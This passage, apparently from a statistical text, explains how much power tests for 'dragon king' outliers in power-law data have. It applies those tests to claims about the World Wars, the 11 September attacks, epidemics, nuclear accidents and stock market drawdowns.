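Adding data beyond 20 or 30 events barely reduces how large an event must be to be detected. Under the null hypothesis, the largest event is at least R times the second with probability R^(−α), however many events there are. Even an analyst who knew α exactly would need a ratio of at least 20^(1/α) for significance at the 0.05 level. Smaller events help to estimate α but give no other information about the largest event. Following Pisarenko and Sornette's advice to use only the top 20 to 30 events therefore loses little power. Their more lenient cutoff of 0.10 lowers the minimum ratio to 10^(1/α), which is 3.2, 10 and 100 for α of 2, 1 and 0.5.

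The limit varies greatly between real kinds of event. The table below uses α values that Wheatley and Sornette fitted to market drawdowns, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and values that Sornette collected in 2009 for earthquakes and wars.

| Events | α | Lowest detectable ratio of largest to second |
|---|---|---|
| Drawdowns within the trading day | 4.1 to 4.8 | About 2 |
| Deaths in epidemics since 1960 | 1.05 | 17 |
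| Energy of earthquakes | 0.67 | 89 |
| Cost of nuclear accidents | 0.61 | 136 |
| Intensity of wars | 0.4 | 1,800 |

For earthquakes, an energy ratio of 89 is a magnitude difference of 1.3. The figures for the heaviest tails are rough because α is in the exponent. The nuclear estimate of α has a standard error of 0.14. Raising α by that much reduces the required ratio from 136 to 54, while lowering it by the same amount increases the ratio to 590.

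### The chance of catching a real amplification

Suppose that a mechanism multiplies the largest event by M. Before the amplification, the event only had to be 20^(1/α)/M times as large as the second to end up beyond the limit. Ordinary chance produces a ratio that large with probability (20^(1/α)/M)^(−α), so in large samples

power = 0.05 × M^α

up to a maximum of 1. With M = 1 there is no amplification, and the formula gives the false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

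| Amplification M | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The power in smaller samples is never higher than in a large sample, and is usually only slightly lower. With 20 events, the DK-test detects a tenfold amplification 16 percent of the time if α is 0.5, 47 percent if α is 1 and 99 percent if α is 2. For an 80 percent chance of detection, even in a large sample, the mechanism must multiply the event's size by 256 if α is 0.5, by 16 if α is 1 and by 4 if α is 2.

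The test is weakest for heavy tails, where the largest events also cause most of the damage. This is because amplification by M always adds ln M to the top gap, while the gap that chance produces has a mean and a standard deviation of 1/α. A tenfold amplification adds 2.3, which is large compared with the average chance gap of 0.5 when α is 2, but not compared with the average of 2 when α is 0.5.

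The formula overstates the test's power when the mechanism can amplify any event, not only the largest. A randomly chosen event has only a 1 in n chance of being the largest before amplification, so the power falls to M^α/(20n), as long as M^α is no more than 20. With 20 events and α = 1, the DK-test would flag a randomly chosen event only 2.5 percent of the time after a tenfold amplification, because most such events would grow from small to middling and not stand out. After a thousandfold amplification, it would flag the event 83 percent of the time, if the analyst knew α.

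### The size that the max-to-sum test requires

The max-to-sum test compares the giant's log excess with the total for all the events, so the size it requires is a multiple of the threshold u rather than of the second-largest event. With 50 events, the p-value reaches 0.05 when the giant's share of the total is 0.131, which makes its log excess 0.151 (0.131/0.869) times the sum of the other 49. That sum is about 49/α, so the giant needs a log excess of about 7.41/α. Its size must be about 41 times u if α is 2, 1,650 times u if α is 1, and 2.7 million times u if α is 0.5. If u is 1,000 deaths, the last of these is 2.7 billion deaths.

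This test also has a minimum size it can detect, even if the power law extends below u and the analyst can use thousands of smaller events to estimate α almost exactly. The chance that at least one of the 50 events above u reaches a given size is 5 percent when each has a chance of about 1 in 975. To be detected at the 5 percent level, the giant must therefore be at least 975^(1/α) times u, which is 31, 975 or 950,000 times u for α = 2, 1 or 0.5.

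The power against an amplification of the largest event follows from the same reasoning. Without amplification, the largest event stays below the critical size with probability 0.95. Multiplying it by M makes each event's chance of being large enough M^α times as high, so the probability of staying below becomes about 0.95^(M^α), and

power = 1 − 0.95^(M^α)

when α is known. For a tenfold amplification, this gives 15 percent if α is 0.5, 40 percent if α is 1 and 99 percent if α is 2.

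These figures are slightly lower than those of the DK-test, although Wheatley and Sornette found the max-to-sum test more powerful against a single outlier. The results differ because their outlier had roughly the same size in every simulated sample, regardless of the other events, so the DK-test missed it whenever the second-largest event was also large. A mechanism that multiplies whichever event is already the largest always widens the gap between it and the second-largest, which favours the DK-test. The max-to-sum test is the better choice if the mechanism produces events of a characteristic size, as a rupture of the whole system would.

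### What a non-significant result means

When a test has low statistical power, a negative result is weak evidence that there are no outliers. Some seismologists believe that "characteristic" earthquakes recur at nearly the same size on the same fault. Several studies have tested whether these earthquakes are too large for the power law that describes the smaller ones, and have failed to reject the power law. Li and Sornette object that those studies did not consider the statistical power of their tests. The objection is fair, but it is not evidence for characteristic earthquakes.

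A negative result is stronger evidence against amplification when the test has more power. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a mechanism amplified the largest of 20 events tenfold and that nothing did. If the DK-test then comes out negative, the probability of amplification should fall from 50 percent to about 1 percent when α is 2, to 36 percent when α is 1, and only to 47 percent when α is 0.5. When α is 0.5, a positive result would not settle much either, since it would raise the probability only to 76 percent.

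It is more informative to report which amplifications the data allow. Let R be the observed ratio of the largest event to the second. If the largest event was already the largest before the mechanism acted, M cannot be greater than R, because the original event was at least as large as the second. Dividing R by the ratio that the DK-test requires gives a lower limit with 95 percent confidence. In the invented record, the giant killed 59 times as many people as the next disaster and the required ratio for ten events is 35, so the amplification was between 1.7 and 59. (If the event was not originally the largest, the amplification could have been greater still.)

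In a record of 20 events with α = 0.5, a largest event 20 times the size of the second is far from significant, because the required ratio is 658. The limits on the amplification factor run from below one to 20, so the data are compatible with no amplification and also with a tenfold amplification. Such a result is therefore not evidence that the mechanism does not exist.

### Several dragon kings in one record

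More ordinary events hardly help, but more dragon kings do. Suppose that a mechanism multiplies k of the n events by M, choosing them at random. All k then exceed M times u. The number of ordinary events above that size averages n × M^(−α) and typically varies by about the square root of that number. The dragon kings are noticeable if k is larger than this variation, which means

k² × M^α > n

leaving out constant factors. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, derive a condition equivalent to this one for exponential data, such as log excesses, in very large samples where k is less than about √n.

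A test that looks only at the largest event needs more. The largest of k amplified events is typically about M × k^(1/α) times u, and the largest of n ordinary events about n^(1/α) times u. The first exceeds the second only if k × M^α > n. For 1,000 events, the two conditions give these minimum amplifications:

| Dragon kings among 1,000 events | Method | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
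| 10 | Look at the largest event | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | Count the events above a given size | 10 | 100 |

These are boundaries in the limit of large samples, and a convincing detection in a real record would need amplifications several times larger.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied the same problem for data that follow a bell curve. They found that every method fails when the combination of the outliers' size and number falls below a certain boundary. For bell-curve data, testing only the largest value is as good as any method when outliers are very rare, but Arias-Castro and Ying find that it is always inferior for exponential data. Donoho and Jin's higher criticism test compares the number of values above every threshold with the number expected, then takes the largest standardized difference. The analyst does not have to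 know the number or size of the outliers. Arias-Castro and Ying show that the test works for exponential data but falls short when the data have power-law tails and outliers are shifted by a fixed amount. Analysts who use it to look for dragon kings should therefore work with log excesses, where multiplying by M becomes a shift of ln M.

### Pooling records

When each record is likely to contain at most one dragon king, the analyst can combine several records. Pisarenko and Sornette recommend collecting dragon kings from different time series for this reason. One way to combine the records is Fisher's method, in which the analyst runs the DK-test on each record and adds up the values of −ln(p). Under the null hypothesis, each value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so twice the sum over k independent records has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

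In large samples, an amplification by M adds α × ln M to each record's −ln(p). The additions accumulate in proportion to the number of records, while the random variation grows only with its square root. For a tenfold amplification with α = 0.5, which a single test catches 16 percent of the time, the power rises quickly:

| Records, each with one amplified giant | Power at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|
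| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 99% |

Fisher's method allows each record to have its own α and its own threshold, but it assumes that the mechanism acted in most of them. If only one of the ten records contains an amplified giant, the power of the pooled test falls to 9 percent, which is lower than the power of a test on that record alone.

The analyst also has to include every comparable record, not just those with a conspicuous largest event. If 20 records all follow pure power laws and an analyst pools the five with the smallest p-values, the combined p-value will typically be about 0.01, even though none contains an outlier.

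Merging the events themselves into one sample requires the stronger assumption that all the records share the same α above comparable thresholds. Mixing unlike records can create a false outlier or hide a real one, so Li and Sornette test each cluster of earthquakes separately.

Records that share a cause are not independent, however the analyst combines them. For example, five European stock indices fell on the day of the London bombings, and pooling their p-values would count one shock five times.

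## Judge the claims about wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics

World War II, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 1918 influenza are candidates for dragon kings because each killed exceptionally many people and has a plausible special cause. The tests do not show World War II to be unusually large, but they come close to identifying the 2001 attacks as an outlier. The 1918 influenza lies far above the law that fits modern outbreaks, but part of that excess may come from how a database counts epidemics.

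### The World Wars

The usual record of wars between states is the Correlates of War data set, which counts soldiers killed in battle and leaves out wars with fewer than 1,000 such deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates Clauset's 2018 analysis of the data set's 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. An automatic procedure set the threshold at 7,061 battle deaths, which left 51 wars and gave an α of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07. The fit includes both World Wars. Of the artificial samples Clauset drew from the fitted law, 78 percent deviated from it at least as much as the real wars did. The result supports Lewis Fry Richardson's argument in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law.

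A good overall fit is weak evidence about the single largest event, so World War II is worth testing directly. Under this law, the largest of 51 wars would typically kill about 12 million soldiers. World War II killed 16.6 million, according to the data set. There is a 57 percent chance that at least one of the 51 wars would be at least that deadly. The max-to-sum test gives a p-value of 0.59.

The World Wars also came close together. Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, and ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939. When he kept the dates of the 95 wars but drew their sizes at random from the historical ones, about 11 percent of the simulated histories contained a run at least as violent, which makes the actual run unusual but not extreme.

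Adding civil wars to the sample would make the great interstate wars look like outliers merely because they belong to a different population. Civil wars are several times as common as interstate wars, so the fitted line would mostly reflect them. But half of the civil wars since 1946 killed fewer than about 700 people in battle, and a smaller share of them are very large.

### Mass armies and a heavier tail

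Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011), in *Testing Clausewitz*, argue that wars became deadlier after the French Revolution because governments could raise mass armies by appealing to citizens' loyalty to the nation, whereas earlier rulers had relied on mercenaries and professional soldiers. They listed 118 wars since 1495 in which at least one great power fought, and fitted a power law to those with at least 10,000 battle deaths. The exponent α was 0.65 for wars that began before 1789 and 0.35 for later ones. Under these fits, the chance that a war in this group kills at least a million soldiers rose from 5 percent to 20 percent.

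The difference between the two estimates has a p-value of 0.0045. Cederman and colleagues also compared the 75 years before and after every possible date, and the difference was significant at the 0.05 level only for dates between 1780 and 1790. The difference persisted when they divided deaths by the world's population or by its economic output per person. They found the same α in Europe, Asia and the Middle East since 1816, but sizeable differences could go undetected in samples that small.

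Their model starts from the idea that each side finds it easier to recruit when the other side is already recruiting. If S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of soldiers in two countries with populations N₁ and N₂, then

dS₁/dt = g × (S₁/N₁)^b × (S₂/N₂)^c

and the same equation holds for the second country with the roles reversed. Here g is a constant, b measures the effect of a country's own mobilization and c the effect of its opponent's. The two armies grow in proportion to each other, so the equation simplifies to dS/dt = K × S^(b+c), where K is another constant. When b + c is above one, the solution heads for infinity at a definite date, like the runaway growth in cracking materials.

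Suppose that war is equally likely to break out at any moment before that date, and that deaths are proportional to the number of soldiers at that moment. The army exceeds size s only during the last part of the build-up, whose length is proportional to s^(−(b+c−1)). War sizes therefore follow a power law with

α = b + c − 1

The fall in α means that b + c fell from 1.65 to 1.35. Cederman and colleagues interpret this as stronger feedback. S/N is a fraction, so raising it to a lower power gives a larger number. With 1 percent of each population under arms and g unchanged, this change would make recruitment four times as fast.

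The weakest assumption is that an army's size at the outbreak of war determines how many will die. In Cederman and colleagues' data on military personnel, mobilization accelerated during both World Wars and peaked in 1917 and 1945, years after the fighting began. The change in α is better established than this explanation for it.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't make the World Wars dragon kings, because the feedback operates in every war after 1789, large or small, and made the whole tail heavier. Cederman and colleagues, including Sornette, reject the view that World War II was an anomalous outlier. In 2026, Sornette nevertheless included "abrupt cascades of violence" among possible dragon kings.

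The point can be checked against their published list, which contains 19 wars since 1789 with at least 10,000 battle deaths, including World War I with 8.8 million and World War II with 26.5 million. (The second figure is much higher than Clauset's because it comes from another source.) The chance that 19 wars would include at least two as deadly as World War I is 2 percent under the older law, with α = 0.65, and 54 percent under the newer one. The newer α does not depend on the World Wars either, since leaving out their sizes, as in a test for two suspected outliers, gives 0.34.

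Neither test identifies World War II as an outlier. The p-value is 0.69 in the DK-test and 0.80 in the max-to-sum test. Testing the two World Wars together gives 0.66 in the DK-test. The data favor finding an outlier, because the list treats the wars that Germany and Japan started as one event. The World Wars would be outliers if compared with wars of earlier centuries, but the change in the power law after 1789 accounts for this.

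### One process of escalation

If a special mechanism produced the greatest wars, a model without one should fail to reproduce them. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tested this using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. The factor was exactly one in 44 percent of cases, partly because the source often spreads a total evenly over several years. In the other cases, deaths were about as likely to rise as to fall by any given factor. Each additional year of war brought a 10 percent risk of deaths roughly doubling and a 1 percent risk of them rising about tenfold or more.

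The distribution of these factors was similar in civil wars and wars between states. However, civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to de-escalate, while large wars between states did not.

Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars between states by drawing a duration, a death toll for the first year and a series of escalation factors. They had too few yearly records of such wars, so they took the factors from civil wars and multiplied the first-year deaths by 20. This model came close to matching the 95 real wars but produced somewhat too few of the very largest. A version that drew two escalation factors for each year matched the real wars closely. A model without escalation produced no wars large enough.

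The faster model applies the same rule to every interstate war, so it needs no separate amplifier for the greatest wars, despite the shortfall in the slower model. The evidence is limited, because Clauset and colleagues chose the factor of 20 and the doubled pace to suit interstate wars, and they note that other variants also match the data. The model shows that one process is sufficient, but not that only one was at work. Their study was published in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

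### How many deaths a test would need

The negative tests of World War II are weak evidence, because the tail of war sizes is so heavy that hardly any war could stand out. The method for finding the smallest detectable event gives the limit. With 51 wars, the max-to-sum test reaches a p-value of 0.05 when the largest war's log excess is about 7.43/α. With Clauset's α of 0.53 that is 14.0, so the war would have to kill

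7,061 × e^14.0 ≈ 8.7 billion soldiers

This is more than the population of the world. The answer changes enormously with α:

| α | Battle deaths needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.46 (one standard error lower) | 73 billion |
| 0.53 (Clauset's estimate) | 8.7 billion |
| 0.60 (one standard error higher) | 1.7 billion |
| 0.70 | 290 million |
| 1.00 | 12 million |

World War II would pass the test only if α were about 0.96 or more, which is six standard errors above Clauset's estimate.

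The table assumes that the other 50 wars are a typical sample, but the actual 50 are somewhat smaller because they exclude the largest of the 51. With those 50 wars, World War II would have had to kill 3.6 billion soldiers to be significant, when about 2.3 billion people were alive. It would have had to kill about 750 billion in the list of 19 great-power wars, which has a heavier tail and fewer events.

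Even if better data on smaller wars fixed α at exactly 0.53, the requirement would fall only to 3.2 billion deaths. It could fall further only if the tail is thinner than Clauset estimated or the analyst finds a different kind of evidence, such as the yearly course of the fighting.

Extrapolations from the same law show how little we can learn about the future from the test. *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, a *Nautilus* account of Clauset's work, gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. If one were added to the 51 wars, the max-to-sum test would give it a p-value of 0.13, and so would not flag even the worst catastrophe in history as an outlier.

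The DK-test would have only about a 17 percent chance of detecting a tenfold amplification of the largest war. The ratio between the death tolls of the two largest wars is more informative. On the list of great-power wars, World War II killed three times as many soldiers as World War I. If World War II would have been the largest war even without a special mechanism, such a mechanism can have multiplied its deaths by at most three.

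### The limit set by population

Taleb uses a logarithmic transformation to allow for the finite number of people. It would count a war that killed about 65 percent of humanity as 8.7 billion deaths. Detection is therefore possible in principle, but only for a war that killed most people.

By Clauset's figures, battle deaths in World War II were about 0.7 percent of the world's population at the time, and the 1918 influenza killed nearly 3 percent. Both were so far below the limit set by the world's population that this limit could not have made several great events stop at about the same size, as the maximum burst size may have done in the chaotic circuits.

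Clauset argues against dividing war deaths by the world's population, because doing so assumes that every extra person adds equally to the violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The adjustment also doesn't strengthen the case that World War II was a dragon king, since it lowers the ratio of that war's death toll to World War I's from 3 to about 2.4.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

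Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail than wars, so a test is more likely to detect an outlier. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimated an α of about 1.4 for the number of people killed. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack in the record at the time.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, calculated the probability that at least one attack as large as September 11 would occur after 1968. They fitted several heavy-tailed distributions to many resampled versions of the worldwide record and obtained probabilities of 11 to 35 percent. The conclusion was the same when they ended the data in 1998, which excluded September 11 from the fit.

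Their probability means the same thing as the p-value of the U-test, and no part of its range falls below even the lenient cutoff of 0.10. The gap between the two deadliest attacks looks somewhat more unusual. With α = 1.4, the largest event is at least six times the second in about 8 percent of records, and changing α by its standard error of 0.2 in either direction gives 6 to 12 percent. An analyst using the DK-test could have declared a dragon king with a cutoff of 0.10 but not with 0.05. The two approaches give different results partly because the second-deadliest attack was rather small for a tail of this kind.

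The negative result is more informative for terrorist attacks than for wars, because a mechanism that multiplied the death toll of the deadliest attack by ten would almost certainly have produced a significant gap. If the 2001 attacks would have been the deadliest even without such a mechanism, the data are consistent with no amplification or with a death toll multiplied by up to about six.

The collapse of the towers is a plausible amplifier, since it killed most of the victims, and few attacks bring down a building with thousands of people inside. But it is doubtful that the death toll is too large for the fitted power law, and more so since the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023. That attack killed about 1,200 people, which cuts the ratio of the largest toll to the second largest to 2.5 or less. Under the same law, chance produces a ratio of at least 2.5 in 28 percent of records.

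### Epidemics before and after 1960

Wheatley and Sornette claim much stronger evidence for epidemics. They took 1,368 outbreaks between 1900 and 2015 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and added the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The early record lacks many small outbreaks, so they fitted the power law only to events since 1960. A power law with an α of 1.05 (standard error 0.08) fitted the 168 of these events above a threshold of 300 deaths well.

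Their suspected outliers were the 14 events with more than 10,000 deaths, 13 of which happened before 1960. They began with the smallest, a cholera outbreak in Egypt in 1947 that killed 10,276 people, and tested it against the 167 outbreaks since 1960 that killed between 300 and 10,000. The DK-test gave a p-value of 0.002. They concluded that the Egyptian outbreak was an outlier and that all the larger suspected outliers must be too.

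The p-value looks like a mistake. Wheatley and Sornette report 20 events since 1960 with more than 4,300 deaths. The second-largest event in the test must therefore have killed at least 4,300 people, so the cholera outbreak was at most 2.4 times as deadly. A ratio of 2.4 gives a p-value of about 0.4, and a smaller ratio gives a higher p-value. For a p-value of 0.002, the cholera outbreak would have had to be several hundred times as deadly as the next event.

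The fitted law supports the same conclusion. With 168 outbreaks above 300 deaths and α = 1.05, it predicts about four with more than 10,000, so an outbreak the size of the Egyptian one is ordinary under this law. Surprisingly, Wheatley and Sornette count only one event above 10,000 deaths after 1960. That count also seems too low, because the 1968 and 2009 pandemics, which they added, fall in this period.

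Even a correct p-value would not have supported their inference. They count 13 events above 10,000 deaths from 1900 to 1960, or 0.21 a year, against 0.02 a year afterwards, and they attribute most of the fall to sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics. If medicine made all epidemics rarer or less deadly, the early ones would look too large beside the modern ones even if no special mechanism produced them. The modern law gives about 4.6 such events in 60 years, so 13 would be expected if epidemics of every size had been only about three times as frequent before 1960.

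Wheatley and Sornette say that the modern sample shows how outlying the old epidemics would be if they happened now. That is a reasonable comparison, but epidemics that would be outliers today were not necessarily dragon kings in their own time. Testing a pre-1960 event requires a law fitted to the epidemics of its own period, and such a law is hard to estimate because small outbreaks are missing from the records.

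### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza is a much better candidate than the Egyptian cholera, because it killed about 50 million people. The U-test shows how far the great pandemics lie from the law for outbreaks since 1960. Each figure below is the chance that 168 outbreaks would include at least one as deadly as the event named:

| Event | Deaths | Chance under the post-1960 law |
|---|---|---|
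| Cholera in Egypt, 1947 | 10,276 | 98% |
| Influenza, 2009 | 150,000 | 22% |
| Influenza, 1968 | 1 million | 3% |
| COVID-19, reported deaths | 7 million | 0.4% |
| AIDS, up to about 2015 | 36 million | 0.08% |
| Influenza, 1918 | 50 million | 0.06% |

Uncertainty about α does not remove the excess. Lowering it by two standard errors raises the figure for 1918 only to 0.4 percent.

But the figure for 1918 still relies on a power law fitted to a later period, and a heavier tail before 1960 would change the result. Among 13 events above 10,000 deaths, the chance that at least one would reach 50 million is 0.2 percent if α was 1.05, 8 percent if it was 0.6, and 17 percent if it was 0.5. Choosing between these values requires a reasonably complete list of early epidemics.

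Wheatley and Sornette do name a mechanism for the Spanish flu, which is that wartime conditions helped it spread. The first known cases appeared in Kansas in January 1918, and by March more than 100 soldiers were ill at Camp Funston, where over 5,000 recruits were living close together. The army then shipped the men to Europe, and the virus spread among the troops on board and later among the armies at the front. Governments at war censored the news to protect morale and took few precautions.

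This mechanism would leave traces other than the death toll, such as earlier or faster spread along military routes. It is less convincing as an explanation of the number of deaths. The disease infected 500 to 600 million people, about a third of the world's population. Troop movements and censorship could raise that share, but infecting everyone would only have tripled it. In the simple model of a well-mixed population, an outbreak reaches a third of the people when each early case infects 1.2 others.

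The 1918 influenza pandemic was so deadly because about one in eleven infected people died. Crowding and transport explain this death rate only if they also made the virus more lethal, as some biologists have suggested. Otherwise, most of the excess lethality must come from the virus itself and from the lack of antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed. The lack of antibiotics doesn't distinguish 1918 from other epidemics of the time, because doctors had none for those either.

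### Pandemics since 1960

The best evidence for a separate class of epidemics comes from the modern period, because the outbreaks used to fit the power law and the suspected outliers occurred under similar medical conditions. Adding the 1968 pandemic to the outbreaks since 1960 and testing it together with the 2009 pandemic gives a DK-test p-value of at most 0.005. This assumes, as Wheatley and Sornette report, that no other event in the period exceeded 10,000 deaths. Their data do not include COVID-19 and AIDS, which would strengthen the result. COVID-19 has caused about 7 million reported deaths, and estimates based on excess mortality are two to four times as high.

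A plausible reason for the gap is that a disease that spreads easily between countries can keep growing after an ordinary outbreak would have run out of people to infect. This contrast corresponds to the difference in the branching model between outbreaks that take off and those that die out.

The two groups are hard to compare because their epidemics are counted differently. EM-DAT mostly lists an epidemic separately for each country, whereas Wheatley and Sornette added the influenza pandemics with their worldwide death tolls. The current cholera pandemic began in 1961 and has since reached most of the poorer parts of the world, but a country-by-country list splits it into many outbreaks of moderate size. If it were counted as one event, like the influenza pandemics, its death toll would be far above 10,000 and would help to fill the gap between the two groups.

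Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020) instead counts whole epidemics over about 2,500 years and finds a tail so heavy that α is below one. COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza are not exceptional in such a tail, since earlier plagues killed comparable numbers when the world's population was much smaller. But the data depend on historians, who were more likely to record large plagues than small ones, and they combine periods with very different medicine.

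The apparent dragon kings among epidemics may therefore be real or may come from comparing worldwide totals with national ones. To find out which, an analyst could merge the national outbreaks of each disease since 1960 wherever one led to another, then repeat the test on the merged events.

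## Judge the claims about nuclear accidents, market crashes and earthquakes

Nuclear accidents, market crashes and earthquakes are better measured than most wars and epidemics, and specialists can study the mechanisms that might amplify them separately from the data on their sizes. The most convincing dragon king among them is the 2010 flash crash in American stock futures. Whether a nuclear accident counts as a dragon king depends on the test and the sample, while for a large earthquake it depends on which smaller earthquakes the analyst compares it with.

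### Nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency rates accidents on a scale that ends at 7, but in 2015 it published no historical list of its ratings, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compiled their own from reports in English for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They included any accident at a nuclear energy site, or elsewhere in the fuel cycle, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage. They gave each accident a single cost in 2013 dollars, covering destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million per death. Their list had 174 accidents, and the version that Wheatley and Sornette later tested for outliers had 184. Fukushima, at $170 billion, accounts for about 60 percent of the total cost.

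That share does not make Fukushima an outlier, because one event usually dominates the total when α is below one. In a long record from a pure power law, the chance that the largest event makes up more than a share s of the total, for any s of at least one half, is

[sin(πα) / (πα)] × ((1 − s)/s)^α

Wheatley and colleagues estimate an α of about 0.55 for accidents since 1980. With that value, the largest accident accounts for more than 60 percent of the total cost in 46 percent of records. With an α of 0.7, which an earlier study found, it does so in 28 percent of records.

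Wheatley and Sornette looked for outliers in two measures. One was cost. The other was the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, a logarithmic measure of the radiation released, for which the 2015 list had only 33 values. On the radiation scale they suspected Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. On cost they suspected Fukushima, Chernobyl and the 1995 accident at Monju in Japan. The p-values for these groups are:

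| Measure and sample | Robust max | Robust sum | DK-test | Mixture model | Outliers found by the outward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation, top 20 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Radiation, top 15 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Cost, top 20 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cost, top 18 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 3 |
| Cost, top 10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 3 |

For radiation, Wheatley and Sornette rely on the mixture model because the four suspected outliers lie close together, and most other tests are poor at detecting clustered outliers. In simulated samples of 15 with three clustered outliers, the mixture model detected the cluster 93 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the outward test, 13 percent for the robust sum test and 4 percent for the inward robust max test. A p-value of 0.48 from the robust max test is therefore almost no evidence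 against a cluster. Wheatley and Sornette prefer the sample of 15 to the sample of 20 because the larger one bends downward on the graph, which weakens the tests.

A sceptic would answer that Wheatley and Sornette chose both the test and the sample after seeing the cluster. Adding five accidents to the sample raises the mixture model's p-value from 0.01 to 0.06 and reduces the number of outliers the outward test finds from four to none. The mixture model is also the test most prone to false alarms. For accident costs, the mixture model finds no outliers, and Wheatley and Sornette rely instead on the other tests because the suspected outliers are spread out. Either choice is reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that Wheatley and Sornette chose the test based on the pattern in each data set.

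The result for cost is more robust than the one for radiation. Several tests reject the power law for every sample from the top 19 accidents down to the top 8, which easily satisfies the rule of n/10 rejections in a row. Its weakness is that the sample mixes accidents from two periods. Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution of costs changed around 1980, after Three Mile Island. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the tail became much heavier. A test for whether the two periods share one distribution gave a p-value of 0.015. All three suspected outliers come from the later, heavier-tailed period. If many of the ordinary events in the comparison come from the earlier period, they make the fitted tail too thin, and the largest later accidents look more exceptional than they should. Wheatley and Sornette do not describe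 testing the later accidents alone.

Wheatley and Sornette propose that a release of radiation above some threshold turns into a runaway disaster, which is costly if the surroundings are built up. This is plausible because a reactor has several barriers in series, so a release stays small while one of them holds and becomes very large when all of them fail. But several of the suspected outliers fit this account poorly. At Three Mile Island the containment building largely held, and most of what escaped was inert gas that did not settle on the land. That explains the modest damage better than Wheatley and Sornette's suggestion that little property stood nearby. Kyshtym was an explosion in a waste tank, not a reactor accident. Monju was a leak of sodium coolant that released no radiation, so its cost cannot have come from a runaway release. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima are suspected outliers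 on both measures and fit the mechanism.

Wheatley and colleagues report that some nuclear experts reject this kind of statistics altogether. These experts argue that every reactor is unique and that the industry repairs each weakness an accident reveals, so no two accidents happen to the same system. Three Mile Island, for example, led to control-room simulators for individual plants and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers still find stable regularities, although their clients also learn from losses. This is a good defence of estimating an accident rate but a weaker defence of an outlier test, which needs all the ordinary events to share one law, and the break around 1980 shows that they did not.

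### Drawdowns in stock markets

The claim that crashes are outliers started from a simple model in which each day's price change is independent of the last. A run of falls then has the same chance of continuing each day, so long runs are exponentially rare, and the total fall over a run, called a drawdown, has a roughly exponential distribution. In *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, Johansen and Sornette compared real drawdowns with this model and with the stretched exponential, and checked the result against artificial price series. Sornette summarizes the findings in *Critical Market Crashes*. The two models fitted about 98 percent of drawdowns well, but the largest were up to three times as big as expected in nearly every series, with the French CAC 40 index as the one clear exception. Li and colleagues estimated that these large drawdowns occur 10 to 100 times as often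 as predicted.

Only one of the largest one-day falls, that of October 1987, was an outlier. Sornette infers that the extreme drawdowns came from rare episodes in which one day's fall led to another and the falls grew. Like the three-day Nasdaq fall, these drawdowns are evidence that returns on successive days are dependent, but not that a separate process produced the extremes.

Janczura and Weron repeated the analysis on 7,661 daily closing values of the Nasdaq index from February 1971 to May 2000, which gave 1,543 drawdowns. They first fitted a stretched exponential to all of them and reproduced Johansen and Sornette's result, with an exponent of 0.81. Almost all of the largest 10 percent of drawdowns lay outside the 95 percent interval. When they fitted the same kind of curve only to the drawdowns between the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent, even the most extreme drawdowns lay inside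 the interval.

The first fit implies about 13 drawdowns of more than 10 percent over the whole period but only 0.06 of more than 25 percent, yet the index fell by 25 percent in five straight days in April 2000. A few such outliers could be dragon kings, but a misfit across some 150 drawdowns suggests that the curve is wrong, as Janczura and Weron conclude.

Sornette and Ouillon reply that this supports their view. They argue that the smallest 90 percent of drawdowns follow one law and the largest 10 percent another with a fatter tail, so a different mechanism must produce the largest. They are right that a test restricted to the top 10 percent cannot show whether that group as a whole is special. But their reply applies the term "dragon king" too broadly. Most data have a body that differs from the tail, which is why analysts choose a threshold u. If that difference were enough, every event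 above the threshold would be a dragon king, and the term would no longer be reserved for the few that exceed the power law.

### Falls within the trading day

Futures prices recorded every 30 seconds provide far more events. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, by Filimonov and Sornette, reports power-law tails for intraday falls and rises, with outliers beyond them. It identified these outliers with a modified DK-test, but Wheatley and Sornette later found that the modification used the wrong distribution for the test statistic.

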